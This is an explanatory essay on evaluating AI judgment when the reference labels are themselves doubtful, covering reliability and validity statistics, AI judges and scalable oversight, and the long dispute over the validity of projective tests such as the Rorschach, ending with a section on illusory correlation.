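# Evaluating AI judgment when the reference labels lack validity

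## Reliability, validity and reference labels

Researchers usually test an AI system's judgment by comparing its answers with those of human experts. Suppose a system reads transcripts of 100 clinical interviews and decides whether each patient is depressed. It agrees with expert clinicians on 90 patients, and its developers report an accuracy of 90%. But depression has no blood test, and nobody has checked whether the clinicians were right. If they were right about 80 patients, the system could have been right about anywhere from 70 to 90, and the match rate alone cannot narrow that range.

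The clinicians' answers serve here as reference labels, the answers that evaluators treat as correct when they score a system. Evaluators also call them gold labels or ground truth, although these terms suggest more certainty than expert opinions warrant. Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before AI, when they had to decide what they could infer from a test score about a trait that nobody can observe directly. AI evaluators have borrowed much of their vocabulary from that work.

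### Where reference labels come from

The simplest way to make labels is to ask several experts and record their answers. In HealthBench, a large dataset for evaluating medical AI, physicians read a conversation and a model's response, then mark whether the response meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Typically two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

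When raters disagree, an evaluation needs a rule for settling on one label. *MiraMind* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about mental health, used discussion. Two evaluators rated each item independently and agreed on 83% to 92% of items, depending on the quality they were rating. They then discussed their differences, and the resulting consensus became the reference for checking an automatic evaluator. Discussion produces a single label for each item, but that label doesn't show whether the evaluators initially disagreed.

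Other labels come from questionnaires or software. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) compares language models' ratings of interviews with the patients' own answers to the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire on which a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen. The labels in MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can carry out clinical calculations, come from running calculator code on values that GPT-4 extracted from patient notes.

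Once the labels exist, a program scores the model by counting matches or computing a correlation, without checking the labels against the cases they describe. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for classifying scanned documents, estimates that about 10.5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. On those documents, a model scores higher for reproducing the wrong label than for naming the correct category.

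### Three ways labels fail

Random label errors are mistakes with no pattern that a model could learn, such as when a clinician ticks the wrong box or skips a line in the notes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of MedCalc-Bench, describes a label for which GPT-4 apparently mistook a patient's hemoglobin for albumin and so recorded a physiologically impossible value. A single slip like that is close to random, but the error would be systematic if GPT-4 made it whenever the two values appeared side by side.

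Systematic label error follows a pattern, so raters can share it and models can learn it. A second audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), lists more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator code. To convert a fentanyl patch into an equivalent dose of morphine, the code multiplied by 0.13, whereas US guidance from 2022 gives a factor of 2.4. Every label that involved a patch therefore understated the patch's contribution about eighteenfold, and a model that had learned the same wrong factor would have outscored one that followed the guidance. People also acquire systematic errors from a shared textbook or teacher. The long dispute over the Rorschach inkblot test is partly about whether much of a profession acquired errors in this way.

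Sometimes more than one rating of an item is defensible, a condition called rating indeterminacy. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written responses to invented messages about mental health, using a shared rubric. Their intraclass correlations (a reliability coefficient for numerical ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches that prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context, so an average of their ratings may not reflect any of these approaches. Three psychiatrists are a small sample, and people can find good reasons for a careless rating after the fact. But inattention alone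 would not explain why the raters differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

Random error and indeterminacy both make experts disagree, so a low agreement figure is not enough to tell which one is present. Systematic error that all the experts share leaves agreement high.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result across raters, occasions or items. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical account of testing, treats each observed score as a true score plus an error. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the usual definition:

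reliability = true-score variance / (true-score variance + error variance)

Reliability in this sense depends on the people or items being measured as well as on the instrument. The same amount of noise lowers reliability more in a group whose members barely differ than in a varied one. The same test can therefore be less reliable among university students than in the general population of the same age.

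Reliability between raters concerns whether different people, or different models, give the same answer to the same item. The percentage of matching answers is an obvious measure, but it flatters the raters when one answer is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of items and each says "yes" 90% of the time. If they answered independently at those rates, both would say "yes" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the items and both would say "no" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Out of 100 items, both raters say "yes" to 85 and "no" to 5, and they disagree on the other 10. When one says "no", the other agrees only half the time, so if "no" marks an unsafe response, the raters are least reliable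 on the items that matter most.

Lower raw agreement can go with a higher kappa if chance agreement is also lower. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 6 traces abnormal and the other calls 9, so chance agreement is only 0.52 and kappa is 0.69. Kappa also depends slightly on how chance agreement is defined, ranging from 0.68 to 0.70 across the three definitions the paper compares.

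Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a second assessment of the same case gives the same result. The field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, measured it for psychiatric diagnoses. In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual, Seemüller reports a kappa of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The kappa for major depression was 0.28, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite as in the "questionable" range. With a kappa that low, a second round of diagnosis in the opening example would probably change many of the labels, even with equally qualified clinicians.

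Reliability within a test, or internal consistency, concerns whether the items of one test rank people in the same way. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which under some conditions equals the average correlation between the halves of the test across all possible splits. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such a figure, when computed from an AI system's ratings, should not be read as a property of the system. Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on every point of a ten-point checklist was certain in advance, and had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. On the 180 answers with usable output, the model got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, but the consistency coefficient was almost the same for its verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523). In simulations that held the error rate fixed, Zhu moved the coefficient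 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality.

### Validity

Validity is how well the evidence supports what people take a score to mean for a given use, so it can vary between uses of the same test. Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, in *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (2000), note that some scores from human figure drawings may be moderately valid as signs of artistic ability or intelligence but largely invalid as signs of mental illness.

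A construct is a property that a test is meant to measure but that can't be observed directly, such as depression, honesty or alignment. Construct validity is how well a score tracks that property rather than something that accompanies it. In the interview ratings that Lin studied, only 4% of the language-model raters correlated significantly more strongly with depression scores than with PTSD scores. The depression and PTSD questionnaires correlated at 0.84, so the data could hardly have separated the two conditions. But the raters also screened talkative people positive more often than their depression scores predicted, which suggests that the ratings partly tracked talkativeness.

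Criterion validity is how strongly a score is related to a criterion, an outside fact or measure such as a later outcome or an independent diagnosis. Lin used the questionnaire as the criterion and computed, for each rater, the chance that a randomly chosen person who screened positive on it would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 0.5. The raters' values ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75. These values measure how well the ratings predict a self-report, so they are evidence about depression only to the extent that the self-report is.

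Incremental validity is what a test adds to information already available. An AI rating might predict depression quite well from an hour of conversation and still add nothing for a clinician who already has the patient's answers to a two-minute questionnaire. Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that a test's incremental validity depends on what the clinician already has, so it is not a single number.

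Even a test with good evidence of validity may be of little use where the condition is rare. Suppose a test flags 80% of the people who have a condition and clears 80% of those who do not. In a study with equal numbers of each, 80% of the flagged people have the condition. In a clinic where 5% of patients have it, that share falls to about 17%. Lilienfeld and colleagues warn that studies with two equal groups therefore usually overstate how well a test performs in practice.

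### How reliability limits validity

Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them. *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits the formula for this effect, known as attenuation, to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

Suppose an AI system's ratings and a clinical criterion would correlate at 0.6 if both were noise-free, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 respectively. The observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.38. An evaluator who saw 0.38 might well blame the AI system, although most of the loss comes from the criterion. With these reliabilities, even a true correlation of 1 would produce an observed correlation of only 0.63. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the system and the labels share errors,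 the observed correlation can exceed the true one.

Low reliability limits the correlation that an evaluator can observe, but even two perfectly reliable measures will show no correlation if their true correlation is zero. The term "true score" can be misleading here because in classical test theory it covers everything stable in a score, including a stable mistake. If two clinicians both read quietness as depression, their shared error makes patients' scores differ in a repeatable way, which raises the reliability coefficient.

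Lin measured how far reliability and validity can diverge in 880 raters, built from 11 language models with different prompts and scoring rules. The median alpha was 0.91, which most evaluators would call excellent, but the correlation between a rater's alpha and its accuracy against the questionnaire was 0.02. Lin's explanation is that a model can score all eight symptoms from one overall impression, whether or not that impression is right. Raters whose scores changed little when Lin reworded the instructions did tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71. Rewording the instructions could therefore help identify fragile raters, though picking each model's steadiest configuration did no better than a sensible default.

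### AI judges, fuzzy tasks and scalable oversight

An AI judge is a language model that rates the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use AI judges because human rating is slow and expensive. Evaluators commonly check a judge by its agreement with human labels, so any flaw in the labels also affects the check. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost always repeated their own verdicts (test-retest reliability above 0.95) but markedly favoured a response because of its position in the pair.

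How much the labels matter depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others human judgment is systematically flawed.

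Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. One method breaks a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check, and another has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods will be enough for AI alignment research, because someone must still combine many pieces of evidence that share assumptions and may share errors.

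## The dispute over projective tests

In a projective test, a psychologist gives someone ambiguous material, such as an inkblot, and treats the response as evidence about the person's character or mental health. Psychologists have argued over the value of this evidence since at least the 1950s. Trained experts interpreted the tests, many of them following a detailed manual, and clinics and courts relied on their conclusions. AI evaluators now use expert opinions of this kind as reference labels. Such opinions can vary greatly in quality, even when they come from the same expert and the same session.

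### The tests and the projective hypothesis

The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published the best-known projective test in 1921. The examiner hands a person ten symmetrical inkblots, one at a time, and asks what each might be. Collecting the answers takes about 45 minutes, and scoring and interpreting them takes another hour and a half to two hours. Scorers note what the person saw, which part of the blot they used, and which of its features, such as colour or shading, shaped the answer. According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, a scorer can record more than 100 characteristics.

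Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan developed the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) in the 1930s. Its 31 cards mostly show ambiguous social scenes, though one is blank. Examiners usually pick between 5 and 12 cards, and the person being tested makes up a story about each one, including what led to the scene and what the characters are thinking. Most examiners interpret the stories by intuition. In one survey of nearly 100 psychologists who worked in juvenile and family courts, only 3% used a standard scoring system.

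Figure-drawing tests are quicker, since the test-taker only draws one or more people. In 1949 the psychologist Karen Machover linked details of the drawings to traits, such as large eyes to suspiciousness, heavy shading to aggression, and repeated erasures to anxiety.

All these methods rest on the projective hypothesis, which holds that people reveal parts of their personality when they interpret ambiguous material, so an interpreter can infer personality from their answers. Laboratory studies have found little support for Freud's idea of projection, in which people unconsciously attribute their own unwanted traits to others. Most projective tests need only the weaker claim that people's needs and experiences influence how they interpret things, which few psychologists dispute. But that claim is not enough for an interpreter to identify which trait produced a given answer. For example, someone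 may see food in an inkblot because they have a dependent personality or because they are hungry.

Supporters hoped projective tests would get past people's conscious defences and reveal things a questionnaire could not. That hope helps explain why the tests stayed popular despite decades of criticism. In a 1995 survey, 82% of clinical psychologists said they gave the Rorschach at least occasionally.

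### From early criticism to the Comprehensive System

In the 1950s and 1960s, critics complained that the Rorschach had no standard procedure, no adequate norms and little evidence of reliability or validity. Arthur Jensen suggested in 1965 that the progress of clinical psychology could be measured by how quickly the field gave up the test. Defenders replied that clinical experience had confirmed the test's value, as Wood, Nezworski and colleagues (2001) recount in *The Misperception of Psychopathology*. American psychologists were also using five competing scoring systems, so evidence for one did not necessarily apply to another.

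John Exner's Comprehensive System, first published in 1974, replaced this confusion with a single set of rules for giving and scoring the test, along with norms for adults and children. Exner treated the test mainly as a perceptual task and put more weight on how people used the blots than on symbolic readings of what they saw. Successive editions of the manual reported favourable results from hundreds of studies by Exner's organisation, Rorschach Workshops. The system became the most widely used method for scoring the Rorschach, and in 1998 a board of the American Psychological Association praised Exner for the test's "resurrection".

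Most of those hundreds of studies were unpublished. In 1996, Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal argued in *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach* that nobody had adequately demonstrated agreement between scorers for most of the system's scores, and that some important indices were of doubtful validity. Exner agreed in *A Comment on "The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach"* that the system had received less scrutiny than one might have expected. Critics who asked for the unpublished studies learned that these did not exist in a form Exner's group could release.

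Lilienfeld and colleagues compiled the critics' case in 2000. They judged each score separately and called it empirically supported only if several rigorous studies by independent research groups had consistently linked it to a specific symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait. They required independent groups because a single laboratory can repeat the same mistake in every study it runs.

### Norms

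Psychologists decide whether a client's score is unusual by comparing it with norms, the scores of a reference group. In 1999 Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian gave the Rorschach to 123 California adults who were not psychiatric patients. About one in six scored in the pathological range on the Schizophrenia Index of Exner's Comprehensive System. 29% reported at least one reflection, such as an object and its mirror image, which the system treated as a rare sign of narcissism. Nearly all the differences from Exner's norms made these apparently healthy people look disturbed.

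Because one sample from one state might have been unusual, Wood and colleagues pooled 32 other studies of nonpatient adults, and found much the same pattern. The choice of comparison group could greatly change a study's result. Lilienfeld and colleagues reviewed research on detecting child sexual abuse and expressed each difference as *d*, the number of standard deviations between the averages of two groups. On the Rorschach, abused children differed from other children in psychological treatment by a *d* of only 0.08, and from children in the community by 0.23. Studies that compared abused children with Exner's norms found a *d* of 0.60, but ordinary children would also have looked disturbed compared with those norms.

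Defenders of the norms pointed out that a new sample, which Exner recruited by the original procedures, scored much like the old one in preliminary results. But a recruitment method that favoured unusually healthy people the first time would probably do so again, so the new sample supports the norms less than it seems to. The critics have since won most of this argument. *Clarifying Sound and Suspect Use of the Rorschach in Forensic Mental Health* (de Ruiter, Giromini and colleagues, 2023) defends the test, but describes the norms of the system that succeeded Exner's as more accurate and less pathologizing than his.

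### Scoring and the number of responses

Exner maintained that agreement between scorers was 0.85 or better on every score. Acklin and colleagues tested this with two graduate students who had advanced training in Exner's system and at least three years of experience. The students scored responses from 20 patients and 20 nonpatients on about 95 variables. The median reliability was in the low 0.80s, but the reliability of individual scores ranged from about 0.20 to 1.0, and about half fell below 0.85. The Schizophrenia Index reached only 0.45 in one sample and 0.56 in the other.

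Acklin and colleagues considered any coefficient above 0.60 acceptable. Lilienfeld and colleagues thought this too generous for decisions about individuals, and noted that the median for the subtests of a standard intelligence test is about 0.95. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes, since a researcher comparing large groups can tolerate noise that would be unfair to a parent in a custody case. The coefficients are also rough because each sample had 20 people.

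Later studies found higher reliability. De Ruiter and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis of four studies, with an average reliability of 0.89 across 60 scores from the successor system. They report an average of 0.63 for other psychological and psychiatric measures, so trained scorers now agree on the Rorschach more closely than clinicians agree on many of those. It is less clear whether clinicians in ordinary practice score the Rorschach as reliably. In 2000, Lilienfeld and colleagues called their reliability essentially unknown.

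Even if scorers agreed perfectly, many scores would still depend on the number of responses, which researchers write as R. In the Comprehensive System, people could give many or few answers to each card, and many scores were simple totals. Suppose each answer independently has a 10% chance of containing a morbid image, and three such images count as a warning sign. Someone who gives 14 answers has about a 16% chance of reaching three. Someone equally prone to morbid images who gives 28 answers has about a 54% chance.

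Real data showed the same effect. In a 1993 study of psychiatric patients, Gregory Meyer, later a leading defender of the Rorschach, found that the number of responses (R) correlated with several of the system's indices, from 0.25 for the Suicide Constellation to 0.60 for the Hypervigilance Index. Meyer had earlier attributed about 70% of the variability shared among Rorschach scores to R. R also tends to rise with intelligence and to differ between cultural and educational groups, so an index that depends on it can make whole groups look more disturbed.

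Psychologists had known about this problem for half a century. In the 1960s Wayne Holtzman and colleagues built a different inkblot test, with 45 cards and one response per card, but clinicians largely ignored it despite its good research record. In 1992 the psychologist Bill Kinder, who later edited the *Journal of Personality Assessment*, argued against limiting the number of responses (R) on the Rorschach because researchers would then have to collect new norms and new evidence of reliability and validity. He was right that this work would be needed, but avoiding it meant continuing to use scores known to be flawed.

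Artistic skill posed a similar problem for drawing tests. Feldman and Hunt asked art teachers which body parts were hardest to draw, and separately asked clinicians to judge psychological adjustment from students' drawings. The clinicians saw more maladjustment in the parts that were harder to draw, with a correlation of −0.53 between difficulty and rated adjustment.

### Validity, added value and missing studies

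Machover's drawing signs did worst. A review of research from 1967 to 1982 found support for only 2 of 30. Experience did not reliably make judges more accurate either. In a study by Levenberg, judges tried to tell normal children from abnormal ones by their family drawings, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Psychologists with doctorates were right 72% of the time, while interns and hospital secretaries both scored 61%. An expert who had written two books on the test scored 47%.

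Promising signs also tended not to replicate. In 1994 a therapist named Drachnik reported that 14 of 43 sexually abused children had drawn protruding tongues, compared with 2 of 194 other clients, a very large difference (*d* = 1.44). Drachnik wondered whether the children were unconsciously communicating the abuse. Two other studies compared abused children with nonabused children at mental health clinics and found differences of *d* = 0.09 and 0.08.

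The results for the Rorschach were mixed. Odd speech during the test and answers that fitted the blots poorly were related to schizophrenia. The Schizophrenia Index, which draws on both, separated psychotic from nonpsychotic patients. But independent researchers usually found no significant relation between the system's Depression Index and a diagnosis of depression. A separate dependency scale, scored from references to food and similar themes, was related to dependent behaviour.

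A valid score may still add nothing to what a clinician already knows. Psychologists who received Rorschach results on top of other information almost never judged cases more accurately, and in several studies they did worse. Many of those studies probably used older scoring systems, so they are weak evidence against Exner's system. The TAT could also make judgments less accurate. In one experiment, psychologists tried to distinguish psychiatric patients from nurses using the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long self-report questionnaire. They were right 88% of the time with the MMPI alone, and 80% when they also had TAT stories.

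The Rorschach was sometimes more useful in statistical formulas. Adding the Schizophrenia Index to MMPI scores significantly improved predictions of psychotic conditions. Adding the Depression Index raised the correlation with depression diagnoses only from 0.33 to 0.35, too little to justify two or three hours of a psychologist's time. Lilienfeld and colleagues found no evidence of incremental validity for nearly all other scores.

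They also checked for publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished. Across 47 studies of projective tests and child sexual abuse, the average effect was *d* = 0.51 in published studies and 0.24 in unpublished ones. Earlier meta-analyses had put the Rorschach's average validity at a correlation of about 0.30, but they had used only published studies, so that estimate was too high if the bias in abuse research extended to other topics.

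The critics found support for some projective measures, including a handful of Rorschach scores, mostly concerned with disordered thinking, and two ways of scoring the TAT. They found no support for any isolated drawing sign, and they concluded that clinicians were basing many of their inferences on scores that lacked solid evidence.

### The defence

In *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, Woike and McAdams accused the critics of writing a slanted review that focused on misuse. They argued that the TAT measures implicit motives, which people may not be aware of, while questionnaires measure the goals people consciously describe. They cited decades of research linking achievement motivation, as scored from TAT stories, to success in business, and power motivation to holding elected office.

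In a reply printed with that letter, Lilienfeld and colleagues pointed out that they had already listed TAT achievement scoring as supported. They added that its average correlations with real-world achievement were only 0.19 and 0.22, and that most practitioners did not score the stories this way. The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different practices, because researchers had evidence for a careful coding scheme while clinicians mostly relied on their own impressions.

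The *Journal of Personality Assessment* published several replies. One argued that Lilienfeld and colleagues had omitted or misdescribed evidence for the Rorschach and the TAT. In *On the Science of Rorschach Research*, Meyer accused another group of critics of attributing findings to researchers who had not reported them. Meyer also accused these critics of writing that Meyer's data did not support the Rorschach's incremental validity over the MMPI-2, the questionnaire's revised edition, when the data did support it.

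Defenders, including de Ruiter and colleagues, also objected to the standard set by critics, who wanted tests used in court to have validity correlations well above 0.60. Across 708 meta-analytic results on differences between individuals, the median correlation was 0.19, and fewer than 3% reached 0.50. A 2001 review by Meyer and others reported average correlations of 0.33 for the Rorschach and similar tests and 0.24 for self-report personality tests.

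Garb, Florio and Grove (1998), in *The Validity of the Rorschach and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory*, had ranked the tests differently after reanalysing an earlier meta-analysis. In studies designed to confirm a predicted relationship, the MMPI explained 23% to 30% of the variance and the Rorschach 8% to 13%. Taking square roots gives correlations of roughly 0.48 to 0.55 for the MMPI and 0.28 to 0.36 for the Rorschach. The two sides therefore had similar figures for the Rorschach and disagreed mainly about how well the MMPI performed.

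A single average could not show which scores deserved trust. In *The validity of individual Rorschach variables*, Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2013) reviewed the peer-reviewed evidence for each of the Comprehensive System's 65 main variables. They separated external criteria, such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, from self-report. The mean correlation was 0.27 across 770 findings with external criteria, and 0.08 across 386 findings with self-report. They then graded each variable on the external evidence alone.

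| Support | Variables | Typical requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 13 | Correlation of at least 0.33 |
| Good | 17 | Correlation of at least 0.21 |
| Modest | 10 | Weaker correlation, or a similar one that a few null results could overturn |
| Little or none | 13 | Very weak, fragile or nonsignificant result |
| No relevant studies | 12 | Not applicable |

The best-supported variables mostly concerned thinking and perception, such as the Perceptual-Thinking Index. The weakest tended to be very rare responses or newer scales, such as the Egocentricity Index. Thirty of the 65 variables had good or excellent support, more than one would expect from the critics' short list from 2000. The other 35 had modest support or less, though clinicians had been interpreting them for years. Mihura and colleagues described their findings as less positive than those in the system's manual.

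In *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015), the critics Wood, Garb and colleagues agreed that there was compelling evidence for four categories of cognitive scores as signs of cognitive impairment and thought disorder. Garb had called in 1999 for a moratorium on the Rorschach in clinical and forensic settings, and defenders now reported that the critics had lifted it. But the critics withdrew the recommendation only "so far as it applies to the Cognitive Quartet", as quoted in *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion*.

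Publication bias remained in dispute. Wood, Garb and colleagues added unpublished dissertations to the evidence on four other variables and found lower correlations. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*, replied that this reanalysis contained data errors, left out studies and included many poor-quality dissertations, and that their own checks had found no bias. *A Scientific Critique of Rorschach Research* examined the quality of 210 studies from the 2013 meta-analyses and found that none met all five of its criteria for sound Rorschach research.

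### Two readings of 0.27 and 0.08

A correlation of 0.27 means a score accounts for about 7% of the variance in the criterion, and a correlation of 0.08 means less than 1%. Noise explains little of this gap. If the Rorschach scores and the questionnaires each had a reliability of 0.8, Spearman's correction would raise 0.08 only to 0.10.

De Ruiter and colleagues think the low correlation between the Rorschach and questionnaires is to be expected. They regard the Rorschach as a sample of behaviour, in which an examiner watches someone solve an ambiguous visual problem under mild stress. A person who often sees things that do not fit the blots may also misread situations in daily life. Questionnaires record what people believe about themselves and are willing to disclose, and someone whose thinking is disordered may not notice it. On this view, the low correlation is even an advantage, because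 a test that repeated the questionnaire would add nothing.

Critics think this explanation was devised after the predictions had failed. Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that researchers ran hundreds of studies expecting Rorschach scores to correlate with self-report and diagnoses. When the correlations did not appear, some defenders said that agreement with other measures was neither more nor less desirable than disagreement. TAT researchers have been similarly inconsistent. Some say that correlations with self-report should be low, while others have cited positive correlations as evidence of validity. Neither result is evidence for a test if both would count in its favour. The explanation also fits some constructs badly. Depression consists partly of feelings that people can report, so a depression score that is unrelated to those reports needs a good explanation.

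A near-zero correlation between a projective test and a questionnaire can mean that the test measures something the questionnaire misses, or that it measures nothing. The way to tell is to check whether the test score predicts an outside criterion. TAT achievement scores pass this check reasonably well. They correlate at only 0.09 with achievement questionnaires, but at 0.22 with outcomes such as income and occupational success, compared with 0.13 for the questionnaires. Intelligence may explain part of the correlation with outcomes, since it is related to both the stories and the outcomes. The Rorschach's Depression Index generally failed the check, because it usually tracked neither self-report nor diagnosis.

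The defence therefore has to be assessed separately for each score. The averages of 0.27 and 0.08 combine scores for which it works with scores for which it does not. External criteria can also be flawed, for instance when the person making the diagnosis has already seen the test results.

### What R-PAS changed

Exner died in 2006, and about two years later his heirs decided not to develop the Comprehensive System further. Four members of his research council, including Mihura and Meyer, joined a forensic psychologist to write a replacement. They published the Rorschach Performance Assessment System, or R-PAS, in 2011. It uses the same ten inkblots, and many of its scores have direct equivalents in the older system.

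The biggest change in procedure concerns the number of answers. The examiner asks for two or three to each card. Mihura and Meyer (2018), in *Introduction to R-PAS*, explain that when someone gives only one, the examiner encourages another, and after a fourth the examiner takes the card back and repeats the instruction. Most people give 23 or 24 answers in all. R-PAS also expresses many scores as a percentage of the person's answers. Some scores are still totals, but they depend much less on how talkative the person is because the number of answers stays within a narrow range.

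The developers relied heavily on the 2013 meta-analyses to choose which variables to keep. A computer program converts the results to standard scores, like those on an intelligence test, and plots them against the new norms. A psychologist can then see how unusual a result is without learning a separate scale for each variable.

R-PAS still needs more norms for adults and for people in the legal system, according to de Ruiter and colleagues, who include Meyer. Most retest studies are old, and de Ruiter and colleagues expect most scores to correlate at about 0.50 to 0.70 over one or two months. Mihura and Meyer warn that the composite score for suicide risk produces many false positives. Better norms and a more consistent number of answers make a score fairer to the person taking the test, but they cannot make it a measure of depression or narcissism if it was never related to either.

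### Why validity belongs to a score and a use

The Schizophrenia Index has appeared on both sides of this dispute. Two trained scorers agreed poorly on it, and it put about one in six ordinary Californians in the pathological range. It also distinguished psychotic from nonpsychotic patients and improved on the MMPI in predicting psychotic conditions. These findings are compatible, because a score with a reliability of about 0.5 can still correlate up to 0.7 with a perfectly reliable criterion and so can separate two groups of patients on average. But the evidence counts against using the same score and cutoff to decide whether one apparently healthy person is ill.

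The same holds for tests that nobody calls projective. De Ruiter and colleagues cite the manual of a leading intelligence test, on which the general average is 100. In the manual's data, people with autism averaged 80 and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) averaged 97. These differences correspond to correlations of 0.55 and 0.10 with the diagnosis. A psychologist would learn little about the test by averaging the two correlations, and even less about the Rorschach by averaging across 65 variables. Irving Weiner, a prominent defender of the Rorschach, warned in 1996 that such averages may conceal more than they reveal.

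By this point the two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Garb and colleagues (2005) wrote that the moratorium was meant to last until research had shown which scores were valid for which tasks, and that they had always endorsed scores with good reliability, validity and norms. Mihura, Bombel and colleagues, in *Why We Need a Formal Systematic Approach to Validating Psychological Tests*, found discrepancies between the Comprehensive System's manual and the sources it cited. They call for systematic reviews of every psychological test and complain, with some justification, that the Rorschach has faced stricter standards than competing tests.

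Suppose an evaluator labeled a set of patients using a psychologist's Rorschach reports, then tested an AI system against those labels. The labels for disordered thinking would have reasonable evidence behind them, but labels for depression based on the old Depression Index would have very little, even though the psychologist had reported both with equal confidence.

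## How human and machine raters can agree and be wrong

Many of the clinicians who interpreted the eyes in a drawing as a sign of suspiciousness had the support of a manual and the agreement of most of their colleagues. In the 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman investigated the source of this kind of agreement and found that people can independently reach the same conclusion even when the material in front of them gives no support for it.

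### Illusory correlation

An illusory correlation is a link that observers report between two kinds of events when the events are unrelated, more weakly related than reported, or related in the opposite direction. In their first clinical study, from 1967, the Chapmans asked clinicians which features of a figure drawing went with which symptoms and traits (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015, *Illusory Correlation*). Of the clinicians, 91% said that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasized head indicated intelligence. Many earlier studies had failed to support these links.

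The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans paired statements with drawings at random and showed every statement equally often with every drawing, so no feature of the drawings was associated with any trait. The students still reported the same links as the clinicians, such as unusual eyes with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with worry about manliness.

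The students had no patients to learn from, but they shared everyday associations with the clinicians, such as the idea that wary people stare. The clinicians' agreement is poor evidence for the links, because people with no relevant experience agreed on them too. The experiment does not prove that the clinicians' beliefs came from these associations, since some clinicians probably took the links from a manual.

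In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the study with the Rorschach. They asked clinicians which answers to the inkblots were signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, DSM-II, then listed as a mental disorder. The great majority named answers that mentioned genitals, the anus, feminine clothing or figures of ambiguous sex. Students again reported the same signs after looking at material in which the signs were unrelated to the statements about people. Psychiatrists have since abandoned the diagnosis itself, so reference labels from that period would have had a further problem that no study of raters could reveal.

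People also see links that don't exist between questionnaire results and behaviour. In 1976 Dowling and Graham paired the names of MMPI scales with ten descriptions of behaviour, such as "sleeps whenever possible", so that no description appeared with one scale more than with another. Undergraduates reported a link for six of the descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI reported a link for nine. Training clearly did not help here, though one experiment with students is not enough to show that it usually makes the problem worse. Other researchers found similar errors with sentence-completion tests and handwriting analysis.

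People make this mistake partly because they remember the cases that fit. Suppose a clinician has seen 40 patients who drew unusual eyes and 60 who drew ordinary ones, and half of each group was suspicious. Unusual eyes therefore did not predict suspiciousness. But the clinician can recall 20 patients who fitted the rule, and is less likely to think of the 30 suspicious patients who drew ordinary eyes. A longer career adds more cases that fit, which may be why clinicians feel that experience confirms the rule.

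Watts and colleagues also blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They know of few tested remedies. Telling people about hindsight bias, a related error, has mostly failed to reduce it, but one group of researchers reduced illusory correlations by helping people understand when they tend to misjudge.

### Agreement through a shared cue

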